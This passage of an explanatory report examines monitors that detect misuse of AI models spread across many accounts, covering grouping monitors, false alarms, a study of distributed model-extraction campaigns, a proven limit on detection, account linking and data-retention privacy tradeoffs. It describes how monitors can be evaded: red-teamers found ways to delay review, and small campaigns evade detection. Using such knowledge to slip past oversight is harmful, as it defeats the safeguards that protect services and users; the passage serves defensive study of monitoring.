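Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table shows that, to catch about 85% of campaigns, the grouping monitor had to interrupt a larger share of harmless conversations when there was more traffic, 4.3% compared with roughly 3% at the lower level. It doesn't directly show the advantage narrowing, because its rows use different false positive rates.

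Chance probably explains much of this. Suppose 1% of harmless requests score 0.45 or more by chance. A group with 100 harmless requests would contain about one such request, but a group with 1,000 would contain about ten, enough to fill all five places in the sum. The company can raise the threshold, but it will miss campaigns that leave only weak traces.

Even in the test, most interruptions affected innocent users. A 4.3% interruption rate among 27,200 harmless conversations means about 1,170 interruptions, while the matching stream had only 272 harmful conversations. Misuse would probably be much rarer on a real service.

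In a separate exercise, six people with full knowledge of how the monitor worked spent two months attacking it. They found ways to delay its review, and the researchers used these findings to improve the monitor. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse versions of the same attack in different sessions and accounts.

### People who resemble an offender

A monitor that groups requests by content cannot distinguish one person's similar requests from those of strangers with similar work. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured this problem for distillation. Khilar placed simulated campaigns of 50 accounts among real chat users and looked for groups of accounts whose topics shifted together. On weeks of data held out for a final test, the group monitors caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with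 false alarms in about 2%. In the development data, monitors that scored each account separately had caught almost none.

But harmless groups that ran a standard maths test on the model from 3 or 10 accounts set off one of the group monitors in 79% to 80% of development weeks, about as often as a distillation campaign did. A customer checking whether a model is good enough to buy might do the same. Students with the same homework and companies that run the same script from several accounts also coordinate innocently.

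Khilar proves a limit on how often any such monitor can catch a campaign. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, a harmless group sends requests that are statistically indistinguishable from a campaign's, and that the company accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. Then no test based on requests alone can catch the campaign in more than α/π of weeks. If such groups appear in 10% of weeks and the company accepts false alarms in 1%, it can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time, however complex its classifier.

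When a campaign held 2.5% or less of the accounts, Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable. A campaign of 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 would hold only 0.05%. The grouping monitor for hacking still worked when about 1% of conversations were harmful, probably because pieces of a hacking task look slightly suspicious, while many distillation requests look ordinary.

Payment details, devices and internet addresses can supply the missing evidence. When Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts known and compared their requests with those of all other accounts, he recovered 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts. That result is optimistic, because Khilar set the thresholds with hindsight and assumed that the size of the campaign was known. Like other signals, links between accounts should stay useful for longer if they are hard to avoid.

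These links produce false matches too. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs. If two unrelated accounts match by chance only once in a billion pairs, the company gets 50,000 false links. Other matches are real but innocent, as when a family shares a bank card or students use the same university network. A link to a banned account is therefore a better reason for review than for an automatic ban. The company could instead use it as one signal in a score, much as the Capital One models used past fraud in linked sessions, so that other evidence can outweigh it.

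### Watching everyone to find a few

To find misuse spread across accounts, a company has to store and compare the activity of people it has no reason to suspect. Pramod and colleagues write that "a monitor is a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and this is especially true of a monitor that compares users with one another. Magnet, for example, has to keep a list for every user, because nobody knows in advance whose list will fill up.

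In 2026 Anthropic required business customers whose conversations it had not previously retained to let it keep their conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. It promised to log all access to the data and to delete it after that period unless its systems had flagged it or the law required it to be kept. Businesses objected. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the company dropped the requirement and will let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and decide who reviews flagged activity.

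That arrangement protects customers' secrets, but it could make cross-account monitoring harder. If each customer's data stays in a separate place, nobody can compare one customer's requests with another's unless the customers share something. Deleting data after 30 days would also prevent a company from connecting the parts of a task that someone spreads over three months.

A company could keep scores or yes-or-no answers instead of the conversations. For chats that its systems flag as violations, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Scores reveal less about a person than conversations, and a simple formula can still add them up years later. But once the text is deleted, a reviewer can't check whether an old score was wrong.
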